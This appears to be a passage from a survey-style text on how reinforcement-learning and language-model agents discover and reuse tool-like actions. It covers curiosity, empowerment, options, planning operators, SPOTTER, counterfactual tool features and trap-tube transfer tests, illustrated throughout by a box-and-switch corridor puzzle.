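rⁱ = (error before the update) − (error after the update)

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions is rewarded for pushing a box while it is still learning what the box will do. Static stays unpredictable, so watching it should soon stop being rewarded. A single comparison of prediction error before and after training is noisy, so recent methods train a second network to steady the estimate. Hou and colleagues' network predicts how large the error would have been before the last round of training. Bhaskara and Wang's predicts how much error will remain however long training lasts, and their method rewards the agent only for error above that level. In a grid world that mixed learnable and random events, this method produced a more accurate world model than rewards based on plain prediction error or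 visit counts.

Hou and colleagues compared the two replies in a simulation of a car in a valley. They added a control, similar to a remote, that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. Adding this control cut the share of marked-out regions visited by the agent using controllable features from 90.9% to 12.8%. For the agent rewarded for learning progress, coverage fell only from 76.5% to 67.0%. Four of the six other methods explored more than this agent did without noise, so its advantage is robustness to noise. Even with noise, its lead over the next-best method (67.0% to 61.0%) is small given how much results varied across the five runs.

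These replies deal with novelty that the agent cannot learn or cannot control. But some novelty is learnable, controllable and still useless, such as the push that wedges the box against the end wall. We can't reasonably expect an intrinsic reward to rule this out, because the agent doesn't yet know what will be useful. The agent therefore wastes some effort, and the waste grows with the number of objects that have no use.

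### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew leaves them better prepared. Empowerment measures this kind of preparedness. For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the state it leads to. I is the mutual information between them, which is how many bits an observer learns about the agent's chosen sequence from seeing the final state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its sequences, so empowerment is a channel capacity, a term from information theory. If the environment is deterministic, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps.

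If the box is on the switch, an agent at c2 that looks two steps ahead can reach c1, c2, c3, c4, the doorway and the goal, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If the box is stuck at c6, the agent can reach only c1 to c4, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The better position scores higher even though the calculation doesn't use the goal's reward.

The agent has trouble getting there from the start. From c1, two steps lead to only three states, and the door is shut in all of them. The table shows how many states the agent can reach from each of six positions, with the empowerment in bits in brackets.

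| Agent at | Box at | 1 step | 2 steps | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 (start) | c3 | 2 (1.00) | 3 (1.58) | 16 (4.00) |
| c2 | c3 | 3 (1.58) | 5 (2.32) | 16 (4.00) |
| c3 | c4 | 3 (1.58) | 6 (2.58) | 14 (3.81) |
| c4 | c5 (switch) | 3 (1.58) | 5 (2.32) | 11 (3.46) |
| c2 | c5 (switch) | 4 (2.00) | 6 (2.58) | 11 (3.46) |
| c2 | c6 (stuck) | 3 (1.58) | 4 (2.00) | 5 (2.32) |

*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes a greedy agent that calculates the empowerment of every state it could move to next and goes to the one with the highest value. An agent with a one-step horizon walks to c2 and then has no reason to push the box, because its empowerment would be 1.58 bits either way. An agent with a two-step horizon pushes once and leaves the box at c4, one cell short of the switch. It stops there because it has six reachable states, the most that any position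 in the corridor offers at that horizon, and another push would leave it with five.

Looking further ahead doesn't help here, because empowerment favours keeping options open and this puzzle requires the agent to give some up. With no limit on the horizon, the agent can reach all 16 states from the start, and every push permanently removes some of them, so the greedy agent never pushes the box. At any horizon, pushing the box onto the switch leaves the agent with no more options than it had just before.

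Puzzles with reversible moves suit empowerment better. Salge and colleagues describe an open grid with a box in the middle and an agent that looks five steps ahead. If the agent can push the box and sense where it is, empowerment is highest near the box. If it can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is the same in every cell. A box that the agent cannot push lowers empowerment in the cells around it because it blocks movement. A box beyond the agent's horizon has no effect. Extending the horizon takes much more computation, since an agent with five actions has 5ⁿ sequences to check for n steps, or nearly ten million for ten steps.

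Empowerment picks out good states once the agent knows what its actions do. Salge and colleagues state that it is not designed for exploration, so it complements curiosity. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise argues that existing intrinsic rewards fail in characteristic ways and that some could make up for one another's weaknesses. One of his examples is an agent that settles in a small area because it can switch between many states there, which is roughly what happens to the two-step agent in the corridor.

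Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) have since used empowerment to evaluate language models acting as agents. Their method, EELMA, described in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, uses text records of what an agent did to estimate how much its actual choices, rather than its best possible ones, influence later states. In a 5 × 5 grid, an agent shut in by immovable boxes had the least empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one surrounded by movable boxes had the most.

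In a smaller grid with six movable boxes, the model's empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits when it was not asked to reason before acting, and its task reward fell too. On simulated websites, empowerment rose with reward in three of four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. But one model had high empowerment on a copy of Reddit partly because 40% of its attempts went to real websites, where it had many ways to act but could not complete the task. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, the weaker ones had higher empowerment because they made varied invalid requests that produced varied error messages. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but these are weaknesses of the measure and would apply to newer models too.

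### A robot that learns what it can push

A simulated robot guided by learning progress has learned something close to tool use. In *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation*, Manoury, Nguyen and Buche (2019) placed a two-wheeled robot in a closed room with nine cylinders, some fixed and some movable. The robot could set the power of each wheel and observe the position, size and colour of every object, but it had no task and no built-in action for pushing.

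The robot sometimes acts at random and sometimes sets itself a goal, such as a new position for an object, in an area where its skill has recently been improving. After each episode, it looks for properties that have changed and tries to learn how to control them. If it learns to control them well enough, it stores a new affordance, which consists of a model that predicts the effect of an action, another that finds an action for a desired effect, and a classifier that identifies which objects the affordance applies to.

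In Khetarpal and colleagues' method, the researchers had to specify which outcomes were worth checking for. The robot partly avoids this problem because it chooses its own outcomes, though only from a list of properties that researchers supplied.

In ten runs of 4,000 actions each, the robot usually ended up with 12 affordances, including moving itself, pushing an object and using one object to push another. The rest were correlations that the researchers hadn't expected but considered valid. The robot learned to move within about 25 actions, though at one point it wrongly concluded that its movement depended on where a nearby object was. It first bumped into something at about action 500 and had an affordance for pushing by action 800. By the end it had learned that pushing depends on an object's radius and height, and its classifier accepted all the movable cylinders and rejected the robot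 itself. Versions that relied only on random actions, or set goals whenever they could, never learned to push one object with another.

The researchers then tested standard reinforcement learning methods on the same three tasks, with a reward for each task. When the reward came only at the goal, these methods learned to move but not to push. With extra reward for progress in the right direction, they learned to push in 12,500 to 26,000 steps, compared with fewer than 1,000 for the curious robot. Even with the extra reward, they failed to learn to push one object with another. The only other method that succeeded was CURIOUS, which also uses intrinsic motivation. It took 32,000 steps to reach a level that the robot reached in 2,100.

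The goal-only reward failed, as we would expect from the corridor. The size of the robot's lead is weaker evidence about motivation, because the robot could also plan sequences of actions, and Manoury and colleagues attribute most of its advantage on the movement task to planning.

### Trying everything in the kitchen

Nagarajan and Grauman (2020), in *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, applied the idea of a novelty bonus to interactions instead of places. Their agent explored simulated kitchens and could try to take, put, open, close, turn on, turn off or slice whatever was in front of it. Its reward was

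R = 1 if the interaction succeeds and c(a, o) = 0, otherwise 0

where c(a, o) counts the earlier successes of action a on object o. Opening a particular fridge pays once. The agent also trained a network to mark which parts of its view each action would probably work on, so that success with one cupboard handle made other handles look promising.

The researchers trained the agent in 20 kitchens and tested it in five others. They counted the different interactions it achieved and compared that count with the number available to a program that knew everything about the kitchen.

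| Reward during training | Share of possible interactions achieved | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 9.8% | 2.4% |
| Prediction error | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| New locations | 14.5% | 3.4% |
| New objects seen close up | 16.8% | 4.2% |
| New interactions | 22.2% | 8.5% |

The curious agent did no better than one acting at random, partly because hard-to-predict actions can get in the way of later ones, as when an open cupboard door blocks the agent's path. The interaction bonus also prepared the agent for later tasks. After further training with a task reward, the agent trained with the bonus put a pan on the stove and turned on the burner in 19% of trials, compared with 2.25% for the curious agent. Washing an object in the sink remained hard, with a success rate of 3.75%.

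Slicing is the only one of the seven interactions that needs a tool, and every agent achieved less than 1% of the possible slices. An agent has to find a knife, pick it up and use it on something that can be sliced. It gets a bonus for picking up the knife, but no more than for picking up a spoon, and it gets nothing for holding the knife near an apple. This is a smaller version of the problem with task reward, because the agent gets no signal about the combination until the combination has worked once. Nagarajan and Grauman suggest that future affordance models could take account of what the agent is holding. The agents also had "slice" on their list of actions from the beginning, so they had to discover where slicing works, but not that it is possible.

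### Combining two tools

Active inference, a theory that began as an account of the brain, builds curiosity into planning itself. An active inference agent has beliefs about the world in the form of probabilities, and its goals take the same form, as observations that it expects to make. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that such an agent asks which actions it would most probably have taken if its goals had been achieved. In practice, it prefers the plan π with the lowest expected free energy:

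G(π) = −E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))] − E[ln P(o)]

The first term is the information the agent expects to gain, where D measures how far an observation o would shift its beliefs Q about the state s. The second term measures how well the expected observations match its preferences P. If the agent is also learning the rules, another term is added for information about them. Exploration therefore fades by itself as the agent runs out of things to learn.

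Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, used this method to distinguish finding a tool by chance from inventing one. Their world is a grid of eight rooms, but the agent can enter only two adjacent rooms in the lower row. The left one contains a tool for reaching up and the right one a tool for reaching sideways. If the agent picks up both, they become a compound tool that reaches diagonally. The reward is in one of the other six rooms, and the agent considers all 256 plans of four actions.

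In an experiment by Collis and colleagues, an agent that knew the rules took the shortest route every time. Another agent, which had to learn what its actions did, practised with rewards that needed only one of two tools, then faced a reward in the north-east corner that needed both. Although it knew each tool well, its first attempt took about five steps instead of the optimal three, because it had to explore until it found the compound tool. They call this tool discovery.

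They then had the agent represent tools by two properties, whether it could reach upwards and whether it could reach sideways, instead of four separate possibilities (no tool, one tool, the other tool or both). After the same practice, it made the compound tool at the first opportunity and reached the north-east corner in three steps, although it had never seen the two tools combined. It could work out that the corner required both kinds of reach, and it already knew how to get each.

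In the north-west corner, the agent took more than the optimal four steps because it stopped to find out what dropping a tool would do when it wasn't holding one. When the researchers turned off its information-seeking for that test, it took the shortest route. The agent with the old representation did not, so it was held back by a lack of knowledge rather than by distraction.

Whether this amounts to invention is debatable. The environment joins the tools automatically, so the agent never has to work out how to combine them, which is where Köhler's Sultan got stuck with his second box. Collis and colleagues also acknowledge playing "the role of an intelligent designer" by choosing the two properties themselves. Finding those properties is harder than finding the solution, which follows almost directly once they are given.

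In recent work, the agent does more to find out for itself what an object can do. In *A²-VLA* (2026), an agent looks for the functional parts of new tools, tests its ideas in simulated trials and revises them based on the results, so that a robot can adapt its movements from one tool to another. On a task of moving a ring, studying a wider range of tools generally raised the robot's success rate with tools it hadn't seen before.

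## Turning a discovery into a reusable action

An agent that escapes the corridor for the first time has a record of seven moves: right three times, left twice and up twice. Replaying these moves works only from the same starting position. If the agent starts at c2 instead of c1, the third move to the right pushes the box off the switch and against the end wall. To reuse its discovery, the agent has to store where the discovery applies, what to do at each point and when to stop. To plan with it, the agent also needs to store what will be true afterwards.

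### The discovery as an option

The options that Graves and colleagues used to describe affordances cover the first three requirements. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced them in 1999. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an option is

o = (I, π, β)

The initiation set I contains the states where the option can start. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action while the option is running, and β(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. In the corridor, "put the box on the switch" becomes:

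- I: the five states with the box at c3 or c4
- π: go right, whatever the state
- β: 1 if the box is at c5, otherwise 0

This works from c2 as well as c1, because the option stops when the box arrives and not after a fixed number of moves.

A primitive action is simply an option that lasts one step, so an agent can choose between the two kinds with the same learning rule. After an option that lasts k steps and stops in state s′, the agent shifts its estimate V(s) towards

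r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)

If the agent also has a "leave" option for walking out once the box is in place, the goal is two decisions from the start instead of seven. The value of the start state then becomes positive on the second success rather than the seventh.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that an option's policy can be a hand-written controller or a motion planner instead of one learned through reinforcement learning. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), a language model agent stores an option's three parts as plain text, which the model reads to choose each primitive action.

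### The discovery as a planning operator

An option specifies how to act, but a planner also needs to know what the action achieves. A *planning operator* supplies this with preconditions, the facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, the facts that the action changes. This format goes back to STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. The corridor's two options could have these operators:

```
put-on-switch(box, switch)
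  preconditions: agent, box and switch in line, in that order
  effects:       box on switch; agent beside box

leave(box, switch, door)
  preconditions: box on switch; switch controls door
  effects:       agent outside
```

The first operator's effect supplies a precondition of the second, so a planner can chain them even if the agent has never used them in sequence. Because the operators use variables, they also apply to other boxes and switches. *SCALAR* (2026) stores every skill as both an operator, which describes what the skill achieves, and an option, which specifies how to carry it out.

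A planner's predictions depend on which facts go into the preconditions. The natural precondition for leaving, "door open", is too weak because the door is also open after the fatal push, when the agent itself is standing on the switch. A planner would wrongly predict that the agent can walk out from there. *SkillWrapper* (2025) calls a symbolic model *sound* if carrying out a plan always leads where the planner predicts, so a model with this precondition is unsound.

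*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* similarly warns against treating preconditions as interchangeable with an initiation set, because preconditions summarise when an action applies, but the option must be able to run from the agent's actual state. *SCALAR* notes that an option trained in isolation is rewarded only for its intended effects, with no penalty for any damage. For example, an option for getting the agent onto the switch would earn full reward even if it wedged the box against the wall.

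### MacGyver problems

A planner is stuck if its operators cannot reach the goal. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) names such situations after a television hero who escapes danger with paper clips and rubber bands. In a *MacGyver problem*, an agent with a given body could reach the goal from the start, but not by using only the states, actions and rules it knows about.

In the corridor, the agent whose intents left the box in place had a MacGyver problem, because it could reach the goal only with pushes it had ruled out.

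In one of Sarathy and Scheutz's examples, a robot arm has to move a block without touching it, but its only operators for moving things begin with reaching and grasping. If it discovers that a towel can cover the block and that it can push objects along the surface, it can make an ordinary plan to cover the block and push both along. In another example, the robot has no screwdriver and has to realise that a coin fits the screw.

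They also prove that recognising a MacGyver problem is EXPSPACE-complete in general, which means the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description. A stuck agent therefore often cannot tell whether it lacks some knowledge or the task is impossible. Small grids avoid the computational difficulty, but an exhaustive search still requires the full rules, which the agent lacks, so it has to try actions and see what happens.

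### How SPOTTER fills a gap in a plan

Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2021), in *SPOTTER*, built an agent that plans when it can and uses reinforcement learning when it cannot. They tested it on a grid with two rooms and a locked door between them. The agent and a key start at random places in the left-hand room, and there are three puzzles:

1. The agent has to fetch the key and open the door. Planning alone almost always suffices.
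2. The goal is the same, but a ball directly in front of the door blocks it.
3. The ball still blocks the door, and the agent has to reach a green square in the far corner of the other room.

The agent's operators refer to objects instead of cells. They let it go to an object, pick it up, put it down or use a key. Going to a door requires the door to be unblocked. After the agent puts an object down, the planner treats the door's status as unknown, so no sequence of operators is certain to clear the way. The planner finds no plan in puzzle 2.

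The agent then explores with primitive actions, such as turning, moving forward and picking things up, mostly at random at first. After every step, a ready-made function translates the grid into the planner's facts, and the planner checks whether it can reach the goal from there. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball aside, and the planner finds a plan: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key.

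To identify what made the plan possible, the agent works backwards through it. If σ is the set of facts required after an operator o, the facts required before it are

pre(o) ∪ (σ \ eff(o))

These are the operator's preconditions, plus any facts in σ that the operator does not bring about. The last step opens the door, so before it the agent must be holding the key and facing the locked door. One step earlier, the agent must be holding the key, and the door must be unblocked. At the beginning of the plan, the agent's hands must be free, it must be facing the ball, the key and door must be in the room, and the door must be locked but unblocked.

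Each of these lists becomes a subgoal with its own learner, which receives a reward of 1 for satisfying the list. All the learners train on the same exploration data. Once a learner can reliably reach its subgoal, that subgoal is used as the effects of a new operator.

To find the preconditions, the agent starts with a full description of a situation that the planner can already reach, compares it with situations the learner has visited, and keeps only the facts they share. It accepts a shorter list of facts if the average value of the grid states that match it is above 0.9. With the discount of 0.99 that Sarathy and colleagues used, and a single reward on arrival, a value of 0.9 corresponds to reaching the subgoal in about 11 moves. The agent then stores the learned policy as an option that starts where the preconditions hold and ends when the subgoal is reached.

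Sarathy and colleagues ran the agent ten times, with 10,000 episodes on the first puzzle, 20,000 on the second and 10,000 on the third. It learned the missing operator in the second puzzle and used it in the third without further learning or a drop in performance.

The SPOTTER paper compares its agent with three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. One version used only primitive actions. The other two could also choose the planner's ready-made routines, and one of these used what it learned about the routines to update its estimates for the primitive actions inside them. All three took between 800,000 and a million episodes to converge. They eventually earned more reward than SPOTTER, because the quickest route through a puzzle does not always pass through its subgoals.

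The operator carried over to a new goal but wouldn't carry over to a new layout. Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge that the stored policy would fail if the door moved by even one cell. The operator's symbolic description refers to doors and balls in general, but its policy is a table of moves for particular cells.

The preconditions can also include a lot of irrelevant detail. One discovered operator has more than 100 preconditions, mostly about unnamed objects that are in the room or that the agent is not facing. Longer training helps. In a run of 50,000 episodes on puzzle 2, one learner produced 9,049 versions of the same operator that differed only in their preconditions. By episode 30,000, more general versions had replaced nearly all the earlier ones.

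SPOTTER's discovery was also smaller than it may seem, because the planner's facts already included "blocked". The same method could discover how to use the box in the corridor if its facts included "box on switch". If the only relevant fact were "door open", it could adopt a subgoal that the fatal push also satisfies.

In *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025) took a similar approach with a simulated robot arm that has to put a can in a bin. They disrupted the task in five ways, including a locked door that opened only after the arm approached a sensor. The agent receives a curiosity reward and turns each change it observes into an operator with variables, so picking up an apple gives it an operator for picking up an orange. It plans with these untested operators and rewards itself for following the plan.

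Ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded within 500,000 steps. The new agent adapted fastest to four of the five changes. On the fifth, the locked door, HyGOAL, an earlier system from the same group, was faster and just as successful. The new agent could not plan to use the sensor until it had triggered it by chance, so planning helped least with the change that most resembles a switch puzzle.

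### Changing a task the agent already knows

*NovelGridworlds*, by Goel, Tatiya and colleagues, presents a grid world for testing how agents handle such changes. An agent gathers materials and crafts a bow or a pogo stick, each in an easier and a harder version. The researchers can then add any of 12 novelties, some helpful, some harmful and some irrelevant. For example, an axe may appear that doubles the yield from breaking things, a fence may surround the crafting table, or the control for turning left may start moving the agent forward.

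Their planning agent played ten episodes of each test, and the change came in the sixth. It detected every change and always completed the task, but detecting a new object was evidently much easier than finding a good use for it. Fences raised its costs by 16% to 82%, depending on the task. The axe should have lowered them, but they stayed within 2% of their earlier level, partly because fetching the axe took time and partly because the agent sometimes did not use it.

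A reinforcement learning agent succeeded in 92% of tests on the easier bow task before any change. Its success rate was 80% after the researchers shuffled its controls and trained it further, 29% after they doubled the yield from breaking objects, and zero after they made the walls deadly. The doubled yield should have helped, but Goel and colleagues suspect that the agent hoarded materials, since it earned a reward for every ingredient it collected. They did not test this agent on new objects because adding an item to its inputs is particularly hard.

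Later work has used the same kind of world for agents that combine planning and learning. In *RAPid-Learn* (2022), when an operator fails, the agent learns to get past the failure and stores the solution as another way to carry out that operator. *NovelGym* (2024) provides a more modular grid world for such agents, also with a tool for injecting changes.

### Which features of an object matter

A stored action also has to specify which objects it works with. An agent that has held down a switch with a brown box will overlook a grey one if it records the colour as a requirement, and will waste time trying to push walls if it records that any object works.

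*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a solution with a toy grid. The agent has to move a green ball to a goal, but the ball is stuck on a lava tile. Pushing a brown box onto the lava frees it. A new level has no boxes, so the agent needs a substitute. It can work out what to look for by changing one feature of the box at a time and checking whether the box still frees the ball. It would find that the box must be rigid and movable but can be any colour, so a red ball will do.

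These tests are *counterfactual* because they show what would have happened if the object had been different. Watching boxes work in the original level could not show which feature mattered, since every brown box there was also rigid and movable.

The grid is only an illustration. Real objects do not come with a list of features, and a robot cannot change their shape at will. Akbulut and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 suggest features that might matter for a tool the robot could already use. An editing program produced variants of the tool, and the robot tried them in a physics simulation. It first tested features one at a time, then combined only those that made a difference. Six features with five possible values each would give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but ruling out three features would leave 5³ = 125.

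They tried the method on three tasks. In the first, a robot arm that had learned to pull a puck with a toy hockey stick had to choose among objects such as canes, crowbars and a selfie stick. In the second, the arm had to find a substitute for a wooden spoon used to scoop sweets. In the third, a four-legged robot needed something to step on to reach a high shelf, as Köhler's chimpanzees did. For a task with n suitable objects, the table shows what share of them each method ranked in its top n.

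| Task | Counterfactual tests | GPT-5.2 with an image | Best other vision method | Simulation of every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling | 90% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Scooping | 40% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Reaching | 67% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

The vision-based methods tended to pick objects that looked right but were physically unsuitable, such as crowbars too heavy for the arm. In the pulling tests, the stick's length, weight and angle mattered, while the width and thickness of its blade hardly did. For the step, height and surface area mattered much more than weight.

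A feature must be suggested before it can be tested, and GPT-5.2 missed about 4% of the relevant features. The editing program could not produce about 14% of the proposed changes. Differences between simulation and reality caused two errors in 24 cases, involving a soft toy shoe and a metal spoon. The larger limitation for discovery is that the robot started with a defined purpose for the tool and a working skill for carrying it out. The method extends a known use to new objects but does not discover the original use.

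### Which actions unlock others

Putting the box on the switch matters because it makes another action possible. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGWM*, built a world model that keeps track of such changes. An ordinary world model learns what usually follows an action, and may go on predicting the usual result when the action is impossible. If F(s) is the set of actions available in state s, Zhang and colleagues call an action *structure-changing* when it leads to a state s′ with

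F(s′) ≠ F(s)

Whether an action qualifies depends on how finely we describe actions. With primitive moves, even a step from c1 to c2 qualifies, because the agent can then move left. With the two options "put the box on the switch" and "leave", only two events qualify, the push that puts the box on the switch and the push that takes it off.

AGWM uses a graph to represent what the agent has unlocked. In KeyDungeon, a small grid world, the graph has five entries: finding the key, picking it up, reaching the door, unlocking it and reaching the goal. The graph also records which entries have their prerequisites met. The model predicts how the graph will change and uses the graph when it simulates future steps.

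This helped most where unlocking something visibly changed the screen. Over eight imagined steps, AGWM's average prediction error was about half that of an ordinary world model in KeyDungeon and about a hundredth in Relay, where collecting one item reveals the next. AGWM did slightly worse than the ordinary model in Crafter, a survival game in which crafting a tool changes only a small icon, and much worse in Craftax, a related game with symbolic observations.

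AGWM detected 98.6% of the critical unlocking decisions in Craftax, against 2.5% for the ordinary model, and it also did well on withheld combinations. The comparison is uneven, however, because AGWM had trained on labels for these events, while the researchers assessed the ordinary model by fitting a simple classifier to its internal state afterwards. They also designed each graph by hand, including the links that define what unlocks what, so AGWM learns to recognise when something has been unlocked but does not discover the prerequisites itself.

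AGWM also has a problem with holding switches, because during prediction it allows entries in the graph to turn on but never off. In Craftax, its error grew 1.1-fold over eight steps with this rule and about 137-fold without it, though the results without it varied enormously between runs. The rule suits Craftax, where a pickaxe, once made, permanently allows mining, and it would suit a latching switch. In the corridor, however, even after the fatal push, the model would keep predicting that the agent could leave.

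### Plans inside a network

All these methods store actions in a form that researchers designed. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in DRC, a network with no planner, operators or explicit world model. DRC had learned Sokoban from 250 million steps of play on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and does three rounds of internal computation before every move.

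The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read only the 32 numbers for one square. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted which direction the agent would next step onto the square from. Both did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network evidently worked out this information rather than copying it from the board.

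The predictions across the whole board usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seems to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, extending several at once. In some levels it starts with an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

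A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the plans and watched the agent's behaviour. If g is the set of 32 numbers for a square and wₖ is the direction in those numbers that a probe associates with prediction k, they replaced g with

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers did this in 200 levels where a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. They added the signal for "no box will ever leave this square" along the short route, and the signal for a push towards the long route at the box. In 200 other levels, they used the same method to change the agent's walking route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the longer route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they added random signals of similar size.

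| Layer changed | Walking route: probe signal | Walking route: random signal | Box route: probe signal | Box route: random signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random signals worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely, so the result for box routes in the first layer is not very strong. The difference in the third layer is hard to explain unless the agent acts on these plans. The timing is also consistent with this, because during training the agent began to benefit from extra time to think as the probes began to detect its plans.

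The network can therefore reuse what it has learned about pushing boxes without storing "push the box to the target" as a separate action. Sokoban's rules fix what boxes are for, though, so the network did not have to discover this. Its knowledge is also harder to pass on than SPOTTER's. Another planner can use SPOTTER's operators directly, whereas the probes reveal only the network's plans for particular boards.

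## Tests of transfer to new objects and new combinations

An agent that escapes the corridor every time may have learned that a box can hold down a switch, or only a routine that works in that corridor. A transfer test changes the task in a specified way. It can distinguish these possibilities only if the routine would fail on the changed task.

Suppose three agents can all solve the original corridor. One replays the same seven moves. Another goes right until the door opens, then walks back to the door and leaves. The third has learned that a box on a switch keeps the door open. The table shows how each would do after three changes.

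| Change to the corridor | Replays seven moves | Goes right until the door opens | Knows what the box does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box starts at c4 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Corridor is one cell longer, with the switch at c6 | Fails | Escapes | Escapes |
| Box starts at c4, with an extra switch at c3 | Escapes | Fails | Escapes |

Moving the box makes no difference, because three moves to the right still leave the box on the switch. In the longer corridor, the same three moves leave it one cell short. With the extra switch, the agent that watches the door steps on c3, sees the door open and turns back, so the door shuts. The agent that replays its moves walks over the extra switch and escapes. An agent that passes all three tests isn't using either routine, though it may be using another that these tests don't check for.

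*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of 20 games for language model agents, includes a simple version of this comparison. Ten games repeat the same level in every episode, while the other ten change what the agent sees but keep the underlying rule. An agent can improve at the repeated games by remembering moves, but to improve at the others it has to learn something that carries over from one episode to the next.

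Testing an agent on a new layout is the mildest test of transfer. Tests can also change what objects look like, which objects appear together, or what the objects do. NovelGridworlds introduces changes partway through a run, and XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds, holds out whole tasks for testing.

### The trap tube

Animal researchers have spent decades ruling out routines as explanations for success on one task. Food lies out of reach in a transparent horizontal tube, next to a hole with a trap beneath it. The animal can get the food out by pushing it with a stick from one end, but pushing from the other end drops it into the trap.

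In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (1994), Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this task to four monkeys that could already push food out of a plain tube. Over 140 trials each, three did no better than chance. The fourth, Rb, got 95% right in the last 60 trials.

Further tests showed that Rb was following a rule of putting the stick into the end of the tube farther from the food. That end was always correct because the trap was in the middle of the tube and the food was to one side of it, so Rb could succeed without looking at the trap.

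Chimpanzees did somewhat better. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995), two chimpanzees succeeded well above chance and chose the correct end before inserting the stick. A second experiment ruled out the distance rule, and the researchers favoured the view that these two understood the effect of their actions.

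The review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* explains that experimenters excluded the distance rule by putting the food in the middle and the trap to one side. But an animal can still succeed at that version by always pushing food away from the trap. Chimpanzees tended to do so even when the trap was upside down and could not catch anything.

The upside-down trap is a weaker test than it looks, because an animal that avoids the harmless trap still gets the food, so it has no reason to stop avoiding it, whether or not it understands traps. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience*, a study of pet dogs, used a better control. The dogs tilted a tube by its handles, and the tube had a working trap on one side of the food and a similar-looking trap that did not work on the other. Because there was a trap on each side, the dogs could not choose a direction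 just by avoiding traps.

Failure is also hard to interpret. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that parrots have failed most versions of the task, but suggests that habits such as preferring one side may hide whatever they understand. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, Völter and Call (2014) compared apes that moved food through a maze with their fingers and apes that used a tool. The tool users did worse and did not learn to avoid the traps, but apes that had already learned about the traps had no trouble when given the tool. Keeping track of the tool and the trap at once may demand too much attention. In another experiment, two orangutans and a chimpanzee avoided the trap only when it worked if they could rake the food towards themselves, but they failed when they had to push it.

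### The trap tube as a grid world

Sam Wenke and colleagues turned the task into a grid world in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*. The food sits in a 12 × 12 grid with tube walls on two opposite sides, a trap on the third side and an exit on the fourth. The agent can't pass through any of these, but the food can pass through the exit. At each step the agent chooses a direction to move and a direction to grasp, and a grasped tool moves with it. The agent has 50 steps to push the food out and reach it, and earns a reward of 1 only if it succeeds.

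The test levels vary in three ways, singly and in every combination, which gives seven test sets:

- *Perceptual* transfer changes the layout, including the size of the tube and the positions of the agent, tool, trap and exit.
- *Structural* transfer changes the colours of everything except the agent and the food.
- *Symbolic* transfer swaps the tool's appearance with that of another object, so that something that looks like a trap may work as the tool.

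The names come from research on animals, where they mean something slightly different. Chimpanzees and crows showed structural knowledge by solving a rebuilt apparatus in which the food had to go down a hole, so they had to work out what the holes and barriers did. Changing an object's colour is much more superficial.

The test is still demanding. The trap and the exit are on opposite sides of the food, so once their colours are unfamiliar, the agent may have no way to tell them apart by looking. It has to try one and remember the result, all within the same 50 steps.

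The researchers first trained agents on a single fixed level using PPO, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. PPO alone never solved the level in five training runs, but with a curiosity bonus it solved the level in all five, after about 102,000 episodes on average. Neither version solved any altered level, except when the alteration happened to reproduce the original, so the agents trained with curiosity had learned a routine that worked only on that level.

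The researchers then trained new agents on levels that varied in all three ways at once. The table shows the average share of test levels these agents solved.

| What differs from the original level | PPO | PPO with curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0% | 2% |
| Colours | 0% | 0% |
| Tool's appearance swapped | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Layout and colours | 0% | 0% |
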